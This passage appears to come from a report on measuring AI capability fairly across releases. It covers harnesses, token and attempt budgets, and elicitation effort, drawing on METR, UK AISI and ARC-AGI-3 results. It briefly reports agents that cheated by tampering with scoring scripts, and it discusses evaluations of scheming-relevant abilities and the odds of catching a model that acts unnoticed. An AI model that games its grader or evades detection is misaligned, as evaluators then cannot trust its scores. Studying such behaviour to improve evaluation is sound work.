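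These results don't prove that the harnesses are equivalent. METR says that its adaptations of the two products were rough and that better prompting might have helped moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of the model, might also have used Codex better. METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller increase could still be as large as many gaps between releases.

METR also had preliminary data for the opposite pairings, which suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. This means METR compared Claude Code and Codex with whichever of its own harnesses seemed to suit each model better. Using either harness for both models would probably have lowered one model's score relative to the other's.

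*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, initially argued the opposite of what METR found. It claimed that METR had been underestimating the best systems since May 2025 because METR did not test Claude Code or Codex. The post was corrected after a commenter pointed to METR's results. It also criticized METR's confidence intervals as too wide to separate models that plainly differed. A METR researcher replied that most of this uncertainty comes from the task suite, so differences between models are generally still significant. If that also applies to two harnesses run on the same tasks, METR's test would probably have detected a very large difference between them.

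### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write anything it will need later in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed for its model. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

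The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, with Astra scoring 62.7% at its maximum effort and 99.9% at a lower setting. At maximum effort in both harnesses, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

OpenAI had found the same thing with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again each turn, and it could see less of what it had tried as the game went on. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

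The scoring rule enlarges these differences. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, so a harness that halves wasted moves can more than double the score. A 36-point gap on this benchmark is therefore not comparable with one on a pass-or-fail test.

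TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, an increase of about 55 points. The mixed comparison gives 92 points, and the extra 37 come from the change of harness and settings. Astra was much better than Sol either way, but a smaller apparent improvement between releases could have come entirely from that change.

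### Why the results differ

The gain from switching harnesses depends partly on which harness serves as the baseline. METR detected no gain when it moved Opus 4.5 from ReAct to Claude Code. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, in which the same model scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. On a related benchmark, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which has roughly 100 lines of code, and 77.6% in the far more elaborate OpenHands.

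The tasks differ too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the harness. But they fit the idea that a harness hurts performance mostly by leaving out something the model needs, such as its memory of earlier reasoning, and that further features help less once the essentials are in place.

How much the harness matters relative to the model depends partly on which models and harnesses are compared. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on 100 software tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. The model effect was small partly because they had deliberately picked models of similar strength, and the harness effect was large partly because their weakest harness had no way to retry after a tool failed.

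Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *ShellBench*, which tested twelve models of very different strength in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of conflicting messages. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. The lead author works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, the harness that came first by a hundredth of a point.

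Averaging over models hides how much the harness can affect a single model, though. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 55.4% in Claude Code to 65.3% in a harness called Pi, while the averages of the three leading models were within 1.1 points of each other. Both experiments are consistent with the idea that the harness rarely reverses the order of a weak model and a strong one but can easily reverse the order of two close ones. Successive releases from one developer are often close.

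Whether the choice of harness matters less as models improve depends on the task. On software repairs, Hu and colleagues found in public leaderboard data that moving from the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for a stronger model. The measured improvement between the two models would therefore be about 8 points larger in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. In Hu and colleagues' own experiments on more open-ended programming, richer harnesses could benefit the stronger models more, and a minimal harness would then hide some of the improvement.

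### One harness, the best for each, or both

The scores that Koc and colleagues report for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are a useful case for weighing the possible policies. The two models are rivals rather than successive releases, but the same problem arises when comparing an old model with a new one.

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | Astra by 2.4 |
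| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | Astra by 4.3 |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | Fable by 0.6 |
| Codex | 64.7% | 60.0% | Astra by 4.7 |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | Fable by 7.6 |

**Using one fixed harness for every model** shows which model does better when both run in the same software. It suits trend lines, because a change in the score can't come from a change of harness. The evaluator also doesn't need to retest the old model if everything else has stayed the same.

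A result from a common harness may hold only in that harness. In the table, Astra is 4.7 points ahead when both models run in Codex, but Fable is 7.6 points ahead when both run in Claude Code. An evaluator who builds the common harness around the old model may also miss an improvement in the new one.

A plain, neutral interface doesn't necessarily solve this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older connection that lacked features Anthropic's connection already had. If it did, the same minimal harness took more away from OpenAI's model than from Anthropic's.

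The harness also has to actually stay the same across tests. Commercial products change every few weeks, so "Claude Code" may refer to different harnesses in a spring report and an autumn report. Koc and colleagues list the exact version of each harness they used. *MedicalHarness* holds the checkpoint, tasks, context window and time limit constant when it swaps harnesses. The tool mix-up in the GAIA experiment shows why evaluators should check tools as well.

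**Using the best harness for each model** measures how much each model can do with the best software anyone has found for it. This comes closest to capability as the elicitation gap defines it, so it is the better policy for deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. In the table, the difference between Astra and Fable disappears under this policy because both have a best score of 65.3%.

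The comparison is unfair if evaluators search harder for a harness for one model than for the other. If they try five harnesses with the new model and two with the old, the new model has more chances to find one that suits it and more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose all the harnesses suit a model equally well and chance moves each score independently, with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of five scores will then be about 3.5 points above the true value on average, and the highest of two about 1.7 points above it. The new model would appear to have improved by almost 2 points even if it were no more capable than the old one.

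Evaluators can avoid the luck problem by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another, as METR does with its dev set. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a choice in *Harness-Bench*, using ten models and seven harnesses. Picking a separate harness for each model raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points over using one harness for all. It changed the average score, which includes partial credit, by no more than 0.14 points either way.

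Those averages obscure some very bad matches between model and harness. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that Yao and colleagues ran locally, scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose. For most models, the main benefit of trying several harnesses may be avoiding such a bad match.

Testers can also tailor a harness too closely to a task. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the first score evidently came from what people had built into the harness. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, would therefore exclude harnesses made to solve the benchmark and allow general settings that every customer can use. Safety testers could apply a similar rule, allowing a better file editor but forbidding hints about where a test server keeps its logs.

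ARC Prize will publish Standard and Provider Adapter scores side by side, with separate labels. Readers can use the Standard scores, which come from a common harness, to compare models, and the Provider Adapter scores to judge how much each model can do with a harness tailored to it.

Testing both models in the same two harnesses also shows how much of a difference depends on the match between model and harness. For an old and a new model in harnesses A and B, the quantity to look at is:

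interaction = (new in B − new in A) − (old in B − old in A)

If the interaction is near zero, changing the harness helps both models about equally, and the difference between them is about the same in either harness. With Fable in place of the old model, Astra in place of the new one, Claude Code as A and Codex as B, the interaction is 9.3 − (−3.0), or 12.3 points. That is larger than the difference between the models in either harness, so a single number can't describe how they compare. Zhang and colleagues regard this two-by-two grid as the smallest valid design for separating the model's effect from the harness's.

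A second full set of runs takes time and may be impossible in a one-week access window, though running a sample of tasks in the second harness would at least reveal a serious mismatch. Readers can also confuse the two published scores, as happened with Astra and Sol, so each score needs to be reported with the name of its harness.

### The harness as part of the product

OpenAI objects to generic harnesses because they don't resemble real use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that discards the reasoning measures a system nobody has deployed. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with evaluations that use its production settings. On this view, the model and its harness are one product, and it is artificial to separate them.

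Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes deployment, but they reply that someone ranking models wants to know what the model contributed, and a score for the whole product can't show that. If a developer releases a new model together with a new harness, the product may improve even though the model has barely changed. Users benefit from that improvement, but it would be a mistake to chart it as a gain in model capability.

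Developers use their own models in their own harnesses, often with access to internal code. A test harness that leaves out standard features could therefore make a model look less able to scheme than it would be in actual use. For safety decisions, an evaluator should want a result from the developer's product, or from a harness at least as good.

A model can score higher in another harness than in its developer's own product. METR found that its own harnesses did as well as Claude Code and Codex on its tasks, and Astra and Fable both got their highest ShellBench scores in harnesses that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes. Users can put a model into another harness the day after release, and developers can upgrade their own harnesses without further training. An upgraded harness may also help an old model, so an evaluator who tests a new release in a new harness should, where possible, run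 the old model in it too.

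## Setting token, time and attempt budgets

After choosing a harness, evaluators have to decide how long the model may work in it and how many attempts it gets. A tight budget can widen the elicitation gap without the score showing it, because an attempt that runs out of tokens scores zero like any other failure.

### Tokens, time and reasoning effort

Tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words. Input usually takes up most of a token budget, because the harness sends the history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 200,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed about 10 million tokens in total.

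Small technical differences can change how much work a model can do within a budget. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget METR had used up to that point. The connection to the model had no option for requesting several replies at once, so the harness spent more tokens on each action. METR warns that this can make direct comparisons of token use between models misleading.

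How much a model can do within a time limit depends on how fast the developer's servers respond, so a new model on a crowded test endpoint may get through fewer actions per hour than a released one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a set of UK AISI experiments, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) stopped any single call to a model after 90 minutes but reran every affected attempt.

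The reasoning setting controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Developers' labels for it aren't on a common scale. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high". The setting can make a large difference to results. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the judgment of agents that run scientific experiments, Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote a median of 21,000 tokens per episode at its default setting, and the ranges it gave for its answers contained the true value 99% of the time. At the low setting, it wrote 2,800 tokens, and its ranges contained the true value 80% of the time.

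Money and the endpoint's rate limits restrict all of these choices. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average cost, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

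1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. Someone who compared one model's average over single attempts with another's best of ten could see a rise from 10% to 65% even if the two models were identical.

Independence is a strong assumption. A 10% average may also mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case ten attempts still give 10%. GPT-5's results suggest that real results lie between these two cases, since it solves some tasks every time, some only sometimes and some never.

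METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much picking the best attempts can raise a score. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR also calculated the horizon of a hypothetical "composite" agent that matched the best real agent on each task, and got about 10 hours. It warned that lucky attempts inflate this figure, and doubted that anyone could build an agent that did as well with only one attempt per task.

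Evaluators can also let a model submit several answers within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that this raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but less so for someone answering an open-ended research question.

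Evaluators can use a fixed number of tokens for one long attempt or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the full budget across ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long attempt. A report therefore needs to give the number of attempts and the budget for each.

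The number that matters depends on the threat. A model trying to guess its way through a test of hacking skill may lose nothing by failing nine times. But repeated attempts work against a model trying to act unnoticed, since a 10% chance of being caught on each attempt becomes a 65% chance over ten.

### The dispute over o3's budget

In April 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reader on the forum LessWrong noted that o3 and o4-mini apparently had 16 million tokens per attempt while Claude had only 2 million, and asked whether the larger budget explained some of the improvement. The reader added that it might not, because Claude may have submitted its answers long before reaching its limit.

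Lucas Sato of METR replied that METR had originally chosen 2 million as "high enough to not be a bottleneck", because agents at the time seemed to plateau quite early. He mostly didn't expect a larger budget to help Claude, but said the choice was "possibly outdated by now" and that a colleague was re-evaluating it.

Both positions are reasonable. Different token limits don't bias the comparison if neither model would have done better with more tokens. But if Claude was running out of tokens, o3's lead would be partly due to the budget. The most useful missing number is the share of Claude's failed attempts that ended at the token limit.

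METR (2026) re-estimated both models in January and got 121 minutes for o3 and 60 for Claude, which confirms the order. But the new estimates used a different task suite and the announcement gives no token limits, so we can't tell from them how much the original budgets mattered.

### The plateau test

METR checks whether a budget was large enough by plotting the score against tokens used. At each token count, it counts every attempt that had not yet finished as a failure. If the curve flattens well before the cap, a larger budget would probably have added little. If the curve is still climbing at the cap, the cap probably cut off some successes.

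McFadyen and colleagues put a number on "flat". They take the gain over the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a rate per tenfold increase:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

In the plateau analysis, growth counts as weak if it is under 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. A model that scores 40% at half the budget cap and 42% at the full cap is gaining 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so it is still improving. The threshold is strict because it allows a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes are enough to exceed that. This may be why the plateau results on that benchmark show no clear pattern across models.

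The shape of the curve can also reflect the test setup rather than the model's ability. METR's harness reminds a model to submit when it has nearly run out of tokens, which produces a bump at the end of some curves. A curve may also flatten because the number of steps is limited or the harness handles long histories badly.

A more direct test is to raise the cap and run the tasks again. METR did this in its comparison of harnesses, where Claude Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt. The curve for Opus in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon "barely changed", and METR concluded that the budget probably wasn't a major factor. It did not publish the new figure, so readers can't tell how small the change was. Still, the check shows that the lack of a clear plateau doesn't always mean the budget is limiting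 the model.

METR's curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similarly suggested only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens, though the model generally made productive use of the 32 million it had.

### Cyber tests, where scores keep rising

UK AISI found a different pattern in hacking tasks. In work published in March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular each ran a subset of their private cyber tests on models released up to November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both compacted the history when it grew too long.

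Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

McFadyen and colleagues later analysed ten models on 71 of UK AISI's hacking tasks, under the same 50-million-token cap. By the researchers' definition, all ten were still improving at the cap. Software engineering scores looked much flatter at the top of the budget range. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

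The contrast depends partly on which part of the curve one looks at. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. A cap of 2 million would therefore have been too low for many of the models in that experiment. All of them came out after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is stronger evidence for Sato's doubt about keeping the old limit than for the suspicion that the limit had held Claude back.

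Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its work and recover from mistakes, for example by running code or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, where models answer medical questions without tools, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Many of the abilities needed for scheming involve long work with tools, so evaluators have more reason to expect scores on those abilities to keep rising with larger token budgets. However, none of these experiments tested scheming directly.

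### How a cap can hide a gain

Older models often lost track of what they had done or could not recover from an error, so after a certain point more tokens only prolonged a failed attempt. A model that can recover keeps finding solutions as it uses more tokens, so the same token cap now stops attempts that would have succeeded. The invented scores below illustrate this.

| Tokens per attempt | Old model | New model |
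|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 30% | 33% |
| 10 million | 32% | 45% |
| 50 million | 32% | 52% |

An evaluator who tested the old model at several budgets could reasonably choose 2 million tokens as the standard. Keeping that standard for the new model would make a 20-point improvement look like 3 points.

Better models also attempt longer tasks, and longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task with the time a skilled human needs. Across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, a task that takes a human an hour took millions of tokens, and the trend implies billions for a week of work. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks separate a new model from its predecessor. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it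 with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget has a large effect on UK AISI's time horizons. For hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, the best current models have a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

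The 14-hour figure needs some caution. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* said that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours and that horizons could not be calculated without the 2.5-million-token cap, because the models succeeded too often. If no longer tasks had been added by July, the 14-hour figure comes from extending the fitted curve past the data.

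Later models solved tasks with fewer tokens than earlier ones on four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues measured token use. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of UK AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. A small token cap can reveal a gain in efficiency, but it hides gains in persistence or in the ability to reach harder tasks.

### Equal tokens, equal cost or budget to plateau

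The simplest rule is to give every model the same number of tokens, as UK AISI does for its trend line. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens so that results remain comparable over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the newest models can do. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, but not the sixth; without it, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt as well. Mythos Preview looks more capable than GPT-5.5 on these tasks when both get the same number of tokens, but part of the difference is that Mythos Preview needs fewer tokens.

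Giving each model the same dollar budget avoids treating all tokens as equivalent. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), an accounting benchmark, set budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task and converted them into tokens at each developer's prices. Larger budgets helped most for models with expensive tokens, such as Claude Fable 5, because $1 bought them very few. Dollar costs also depend on how much text the developer's servers have stored from earlier requests, since rereading stored text is much cheaper than processing new text. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) notes that, for this reason, one run can cost several times as much as another with a similar token total.

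Comparing models at equal cost is a good way to estimate what a criminal with a given budget could do. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, observe that tests of security agents commonly measure peak offensive skill under generous budgets, which doesn't provide that estimate. But prices reflect commercial decisions as well as technology. If the new model in the table above costs five times as much per token, the money that buys 10 million tokens for the old model buys 2 million for the new one, and the gain is 1 point. A later price cut would raise the gain to 13 points without any change in either model. Public prices also matter less for scheming inside an AI company, where a model would run on the developer's own computers.

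Under the third rule, each model gets as many tokens as it can use productively, even if one needs ten times as many as the other. This rule suits safety thresholds, as does picking the best harness for each model. METR (2026) points out in a survey of ways to measure model ability that the rule has no definite answer when a model's score keeps rising with more tokens. In the table, the old model has plateaued at 32%, while the new one is still rising at 50 million tokens, so its 52% is a lower bound and the gain is at least 20 points.

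Irregular's "cost per success", the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, offers a cheaper stopping point. It is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and high again at large ones, where many attempts have gone hopelessly wrong. UK AISI suggests looking for the budget at which it is lowest. The success rate may still be rising there, so an evaluator looking for a model's maximum success rate should use a larger budget.

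McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets across a wide shared range. One set of runs per model at a high cap is enough to plot its score at every smaller budget. If the old model was tested with only 2 million tokens and is no longer available, readers can still compare its score with the new model's score at 2 million. The match is imperfect because a model that knows it has 50 million tokens may work differently from one that knows it has 2 million. METR thinks agents should ideally be told their budget, but says it is unclear how much this changes their results.

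## Giving each model comparable elicitation effort

Two models can run with the same token budget and still get unequal elicitation effort if staff spend three weeks fixing one model's failures and a day fixing the other's. Most of this work happens before the scored runs begin, and readers cannot tell from the score how much was done.

### METR's procedure, and what three days would cut

METR sets up access to the model, elicits it on the dev set of practice tasks, runs it on the separate test set, and reviews the results. Setting up access to an unreleased model means arranging security controls and debugging any new connection behavior. With an open-source model, staff look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and doesn't store METR's private tasks.

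METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag attempts in which the model may have cheated, for instance by tampering with the scoring script. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide on any score changes. CAISI has also found agents using their tools to cheat, and built software to search its old transcripts for more cases.

With restarts, repairs and human review, the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR's *autonomy evals guide* describes a more laborious version, in which evaluators also correct failures by hand during the test. METR hoped a small, experienced team could do that in a month.

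The last column below is a rough estimate of what would happen to each step in a three-day access window.

| Step | Needs the model? | In three days |
|---|---|---|
| Set up access | Yes | Takes much of the first day, or longer if the connection misbehaves |
| Learn the model's behaviour | Yes | A few hours |
| Choose and fix a harness on the dev set | Yes | One or two rounds of changes, or none |
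| Make six attempts at each test task | Yes | Fits into a day if nothing breaks |
| Check the token budget | Partly | Staff can plot the curve later but can't rerun with a higher cap |
| Review for cheating and rescore | No | Can wait until access ends, if the deadline allows |

Cutting the number of attempts is usually better than cutting the work on the dev set, though the dev set work is the easiest to drop because evaluators can always reuse the last model's harness. Going from six attempts per task to two would reduce METR's roughly 1,000 runs to about 330. The result would be noisier, but most of the uncertainty in METR's time horizons comes from the choice of tasks, which stays the same. Skipping the harness fixes lowers the score, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that.

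### Sorting real failures from spurious ones

Evaluators need a way to tell which failures to fix. METR suggests in its guidelines that a mistake is spurious if an attentive person could spot and correct it without knowing the subject. Spurious mistakes also tend to recur in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are probably has a fixable problem, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens its plans will use has a real weakness.

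METR sorted the failures of OpenAI's GPT-4o this way in a report dated 7 August 2024. The model worked in a simple harness with a command line, a Python tool and a way to submit answers. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classified 68 (45%) as real, 78 (51%) as spurious and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. In one spurious case, the agent filled a command with so many blank characters that the run broke. A harness with better error handling could have caught this.

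METR also tested whether fixing a spurious mistake would rescue a run. It took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its own reasoning didn't support. It rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one came without the mistake, and let the agent continue, repeating this whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six then failed because of a different fault, in which the agent repeated nearly the same action until it ran out of tokens.

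The way evaluators handle spurious failures can change a score substantially. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of its runs, and its failures divide between spurious and real in the same proportions as GPT-4o's did. If fixing the spurious failures turns four in ten of them into successes, the score rises to about 52%. If evaluators instead count the spurious failures as successes, as METR's guidelines allow, the score rises to about 71%. The four-in-ten figure is only a loose guide, because METR picked those runs from tasks where spurious failures were likely. Still, someone comparing two releases needs to know that the evaluators handled spurious failures the same way both times.

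A month after the GPT-4o report, METR tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that o1-preview did worse than existing public models in a basic harness. It struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, but it seemed better than public models at planning, giving advice and writing code in one go. METR changed the harness to suit those strengths, having o1-preview advise other models and adding a step that chose among several options at each turn. A few days' work brought o1-preview's performance up to about that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model.

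METR still could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do, because a small amount of work had produced a large gain, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the model's reasoning and planning were strong. METR thought only a small proportion of those failures reflected fundamental limitations, whereas it had classified 45% of GPT-4o's mistakes as real. These judgments came from separate reviews and aren't precisely comparable, but they suggest that o1-preview's score was further below its ability than GPT-4o's was. If so, comparing the two scores would understate the improvement.

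METR also tried the adapted harness on other models and found smaller, mixed effects. This showed that the changes were not simply a general upgrade that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been tested without. It didn't show how much Sonnet would have improved if METR had spent a few days working on its particular weaknesses.

The same problem may have affected a test of scheming-relevant capability. In OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research rated o1-preview above GPT-4o on four of five abilities, including reasoning about itself while carrying out a task. For its agent tasks, Apollo used basic agents with "modest capability elicitation effort". If those agents suited o1-preview as badly as METR's basic harness did, Apollo's ratings understate the model's gain over GPT-4o.

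### Why evaluators shouldn't tune on the test set

An evaluator who adjusts the harness while looking at failed test runs tends to produce fixes that work only on those tasks. Suppose three of 100 test tasks use a website that the browsing tool displays badly. Adding code for that one site could raise the score by three points without making the agent better at using any other site. METR therefore advises against treating such a problem as an ordinary bug.

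Rerunning failures can also inflate a score when the fix does nothing. If a model has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, rerunning each failed attempt once raises its expected score to 75%. If evaluators label half of the failures spurious and rerun only those, the expected score is 62.5%. METR's guidelines let evaluators fix spurious failures in test runs and try again, so this bias can occur even when evaluators follow the guidelines. They could avoid it by rerunning every attempt at an affected task, including successful ones.

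METR warns that staff may have fitted the harness too closely to the dev set if the agent scores much higher there than on the test set, especially if it fails in different ways on the two. It suggests also testing a less heavily tuned agent to see whether the tuning is hurting performance. METR also treats a score that falls after evaluators exclude or repeat runs as a warning sign, because a developer may want its model to look less dangerous.

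Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) kept their shortest tasks separate in this way when they introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They wrote all 66 before seeing any AI attempts and developed the prompt on a different set of tasks.

The separation between dev and test sets gets weaker when evaluators reuse the same test set across releases. Staff who have read hundreds of the old model's failed test runs will remember those failures when they set up the new model's harness, even if they look only at the dev set this time. Some of the test set then works like a dev set for the new model. Holding back a few tasks that nobody has used before would give a rough idea of how much this matters.

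### How much effort can change a score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared low and high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 33% under low elicitation and 62.2% under high.

The low figure came from a simple in-house harness. It gave the model a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. When the history grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest messages. The model's instructions were to find the bug, fix it, write a test and run the tests.

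The high figure was the best public leaderboard result for a harness known to use the same model. Someone else had built and run that harness. Pimpale and colleagues say that leading harnesses typically give the model more tools or more computing time per task. Many also build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and for retrying. The 29-point gap therefore reflects differences in budget, some tailoring to the benchmark, and the selection of the best of many attempts by different teams, as well as extra staff work.

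On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% for low elicitation and 66% for high. The forecasters think this was because people had put far less effort into Cybench. So a small gap between low and high elicitation can mean that people have put little effort into a benchmark so far.

On SWE-bench Verified, they forecast that models would reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low. On their trend lines, better elicitation raised scores about as much as almost two years of model releases. They acknowledge that the high-elicitation line is weakened by taking nearly every point from a different harness. The low-elicitation line uses one harness throughout.

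The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power. An evaluator who elicits the new model well and the old one badly could easily mistake a gain of that size for the improvement from a new generation of model.

METR's own elicitation effort has varied widely between models. Starace reports that Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of their models and did lighter elicitation for the rest. They treated their published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. In June 2025, METR spent roughly one workday on each of several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Two to three weeks is 10 to 15 workdays, so the best-tuned models got between 5 and 15 times as much elicitation time, depending on whether those weeks were spent on each model or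 split between the two.

Nobody has measured how much those extra days changed the horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months, so if extra tuning raised a model's horizon by half, that would equal about four months of progress on the trend. An error of that size would have little effect on a line fitted over six years, but it could account for most of the difference between two models released four or five months apart.

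### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute found that elicitation methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks, so its staff spent two months standardising them. Its published summary describes a checklist, which a team could follow roughly in this order:

1. Establish a baseline to measure improvements against, decide what type of analysis to do, and run a small pilot study.
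2. Check that the practice and test tasks are properly separated, that no answers have leaked between them, and that any difference between the two sets is accounted for.
3. Find and fix egregious failures, give the model suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that could help, such as asking it to reason step by step.
4. Write up the results in a standard format, including changes that didn't work.

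When comparing releases, evaluators should use the same baseline for both models, because otherwise they can't tell how much the later work added to each. They should also report the changes that didn't work, since six failed attempts to improve a model, for example, are some evidence that it is near its limit under that kind of elicitation.

The summary doesn't specify how much elicitation work is enough. Neither does a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes. It leaves harness design to other documents, including METR's (2024) example protocol. An evaluator who wants to treat two models equally therefore has to choose which aspects of elicitation to keep the same.

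### Equal hours, equal revisions or a stopping rule

The invented figures below are scores on a dev set as staff revise the harness they built for the old model. The new model is unlike its predecessor, as o1-preview was unlike earlier models, and the first revisions do not address its main problem.

| Revisions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 52% | 33% |
| 2 | 53% | 34% |
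| 3 | 53% | 48% |
| 4 | 53% | 57% |
| 5 | 54% | 58% |
| 6 | 54% | 58% |

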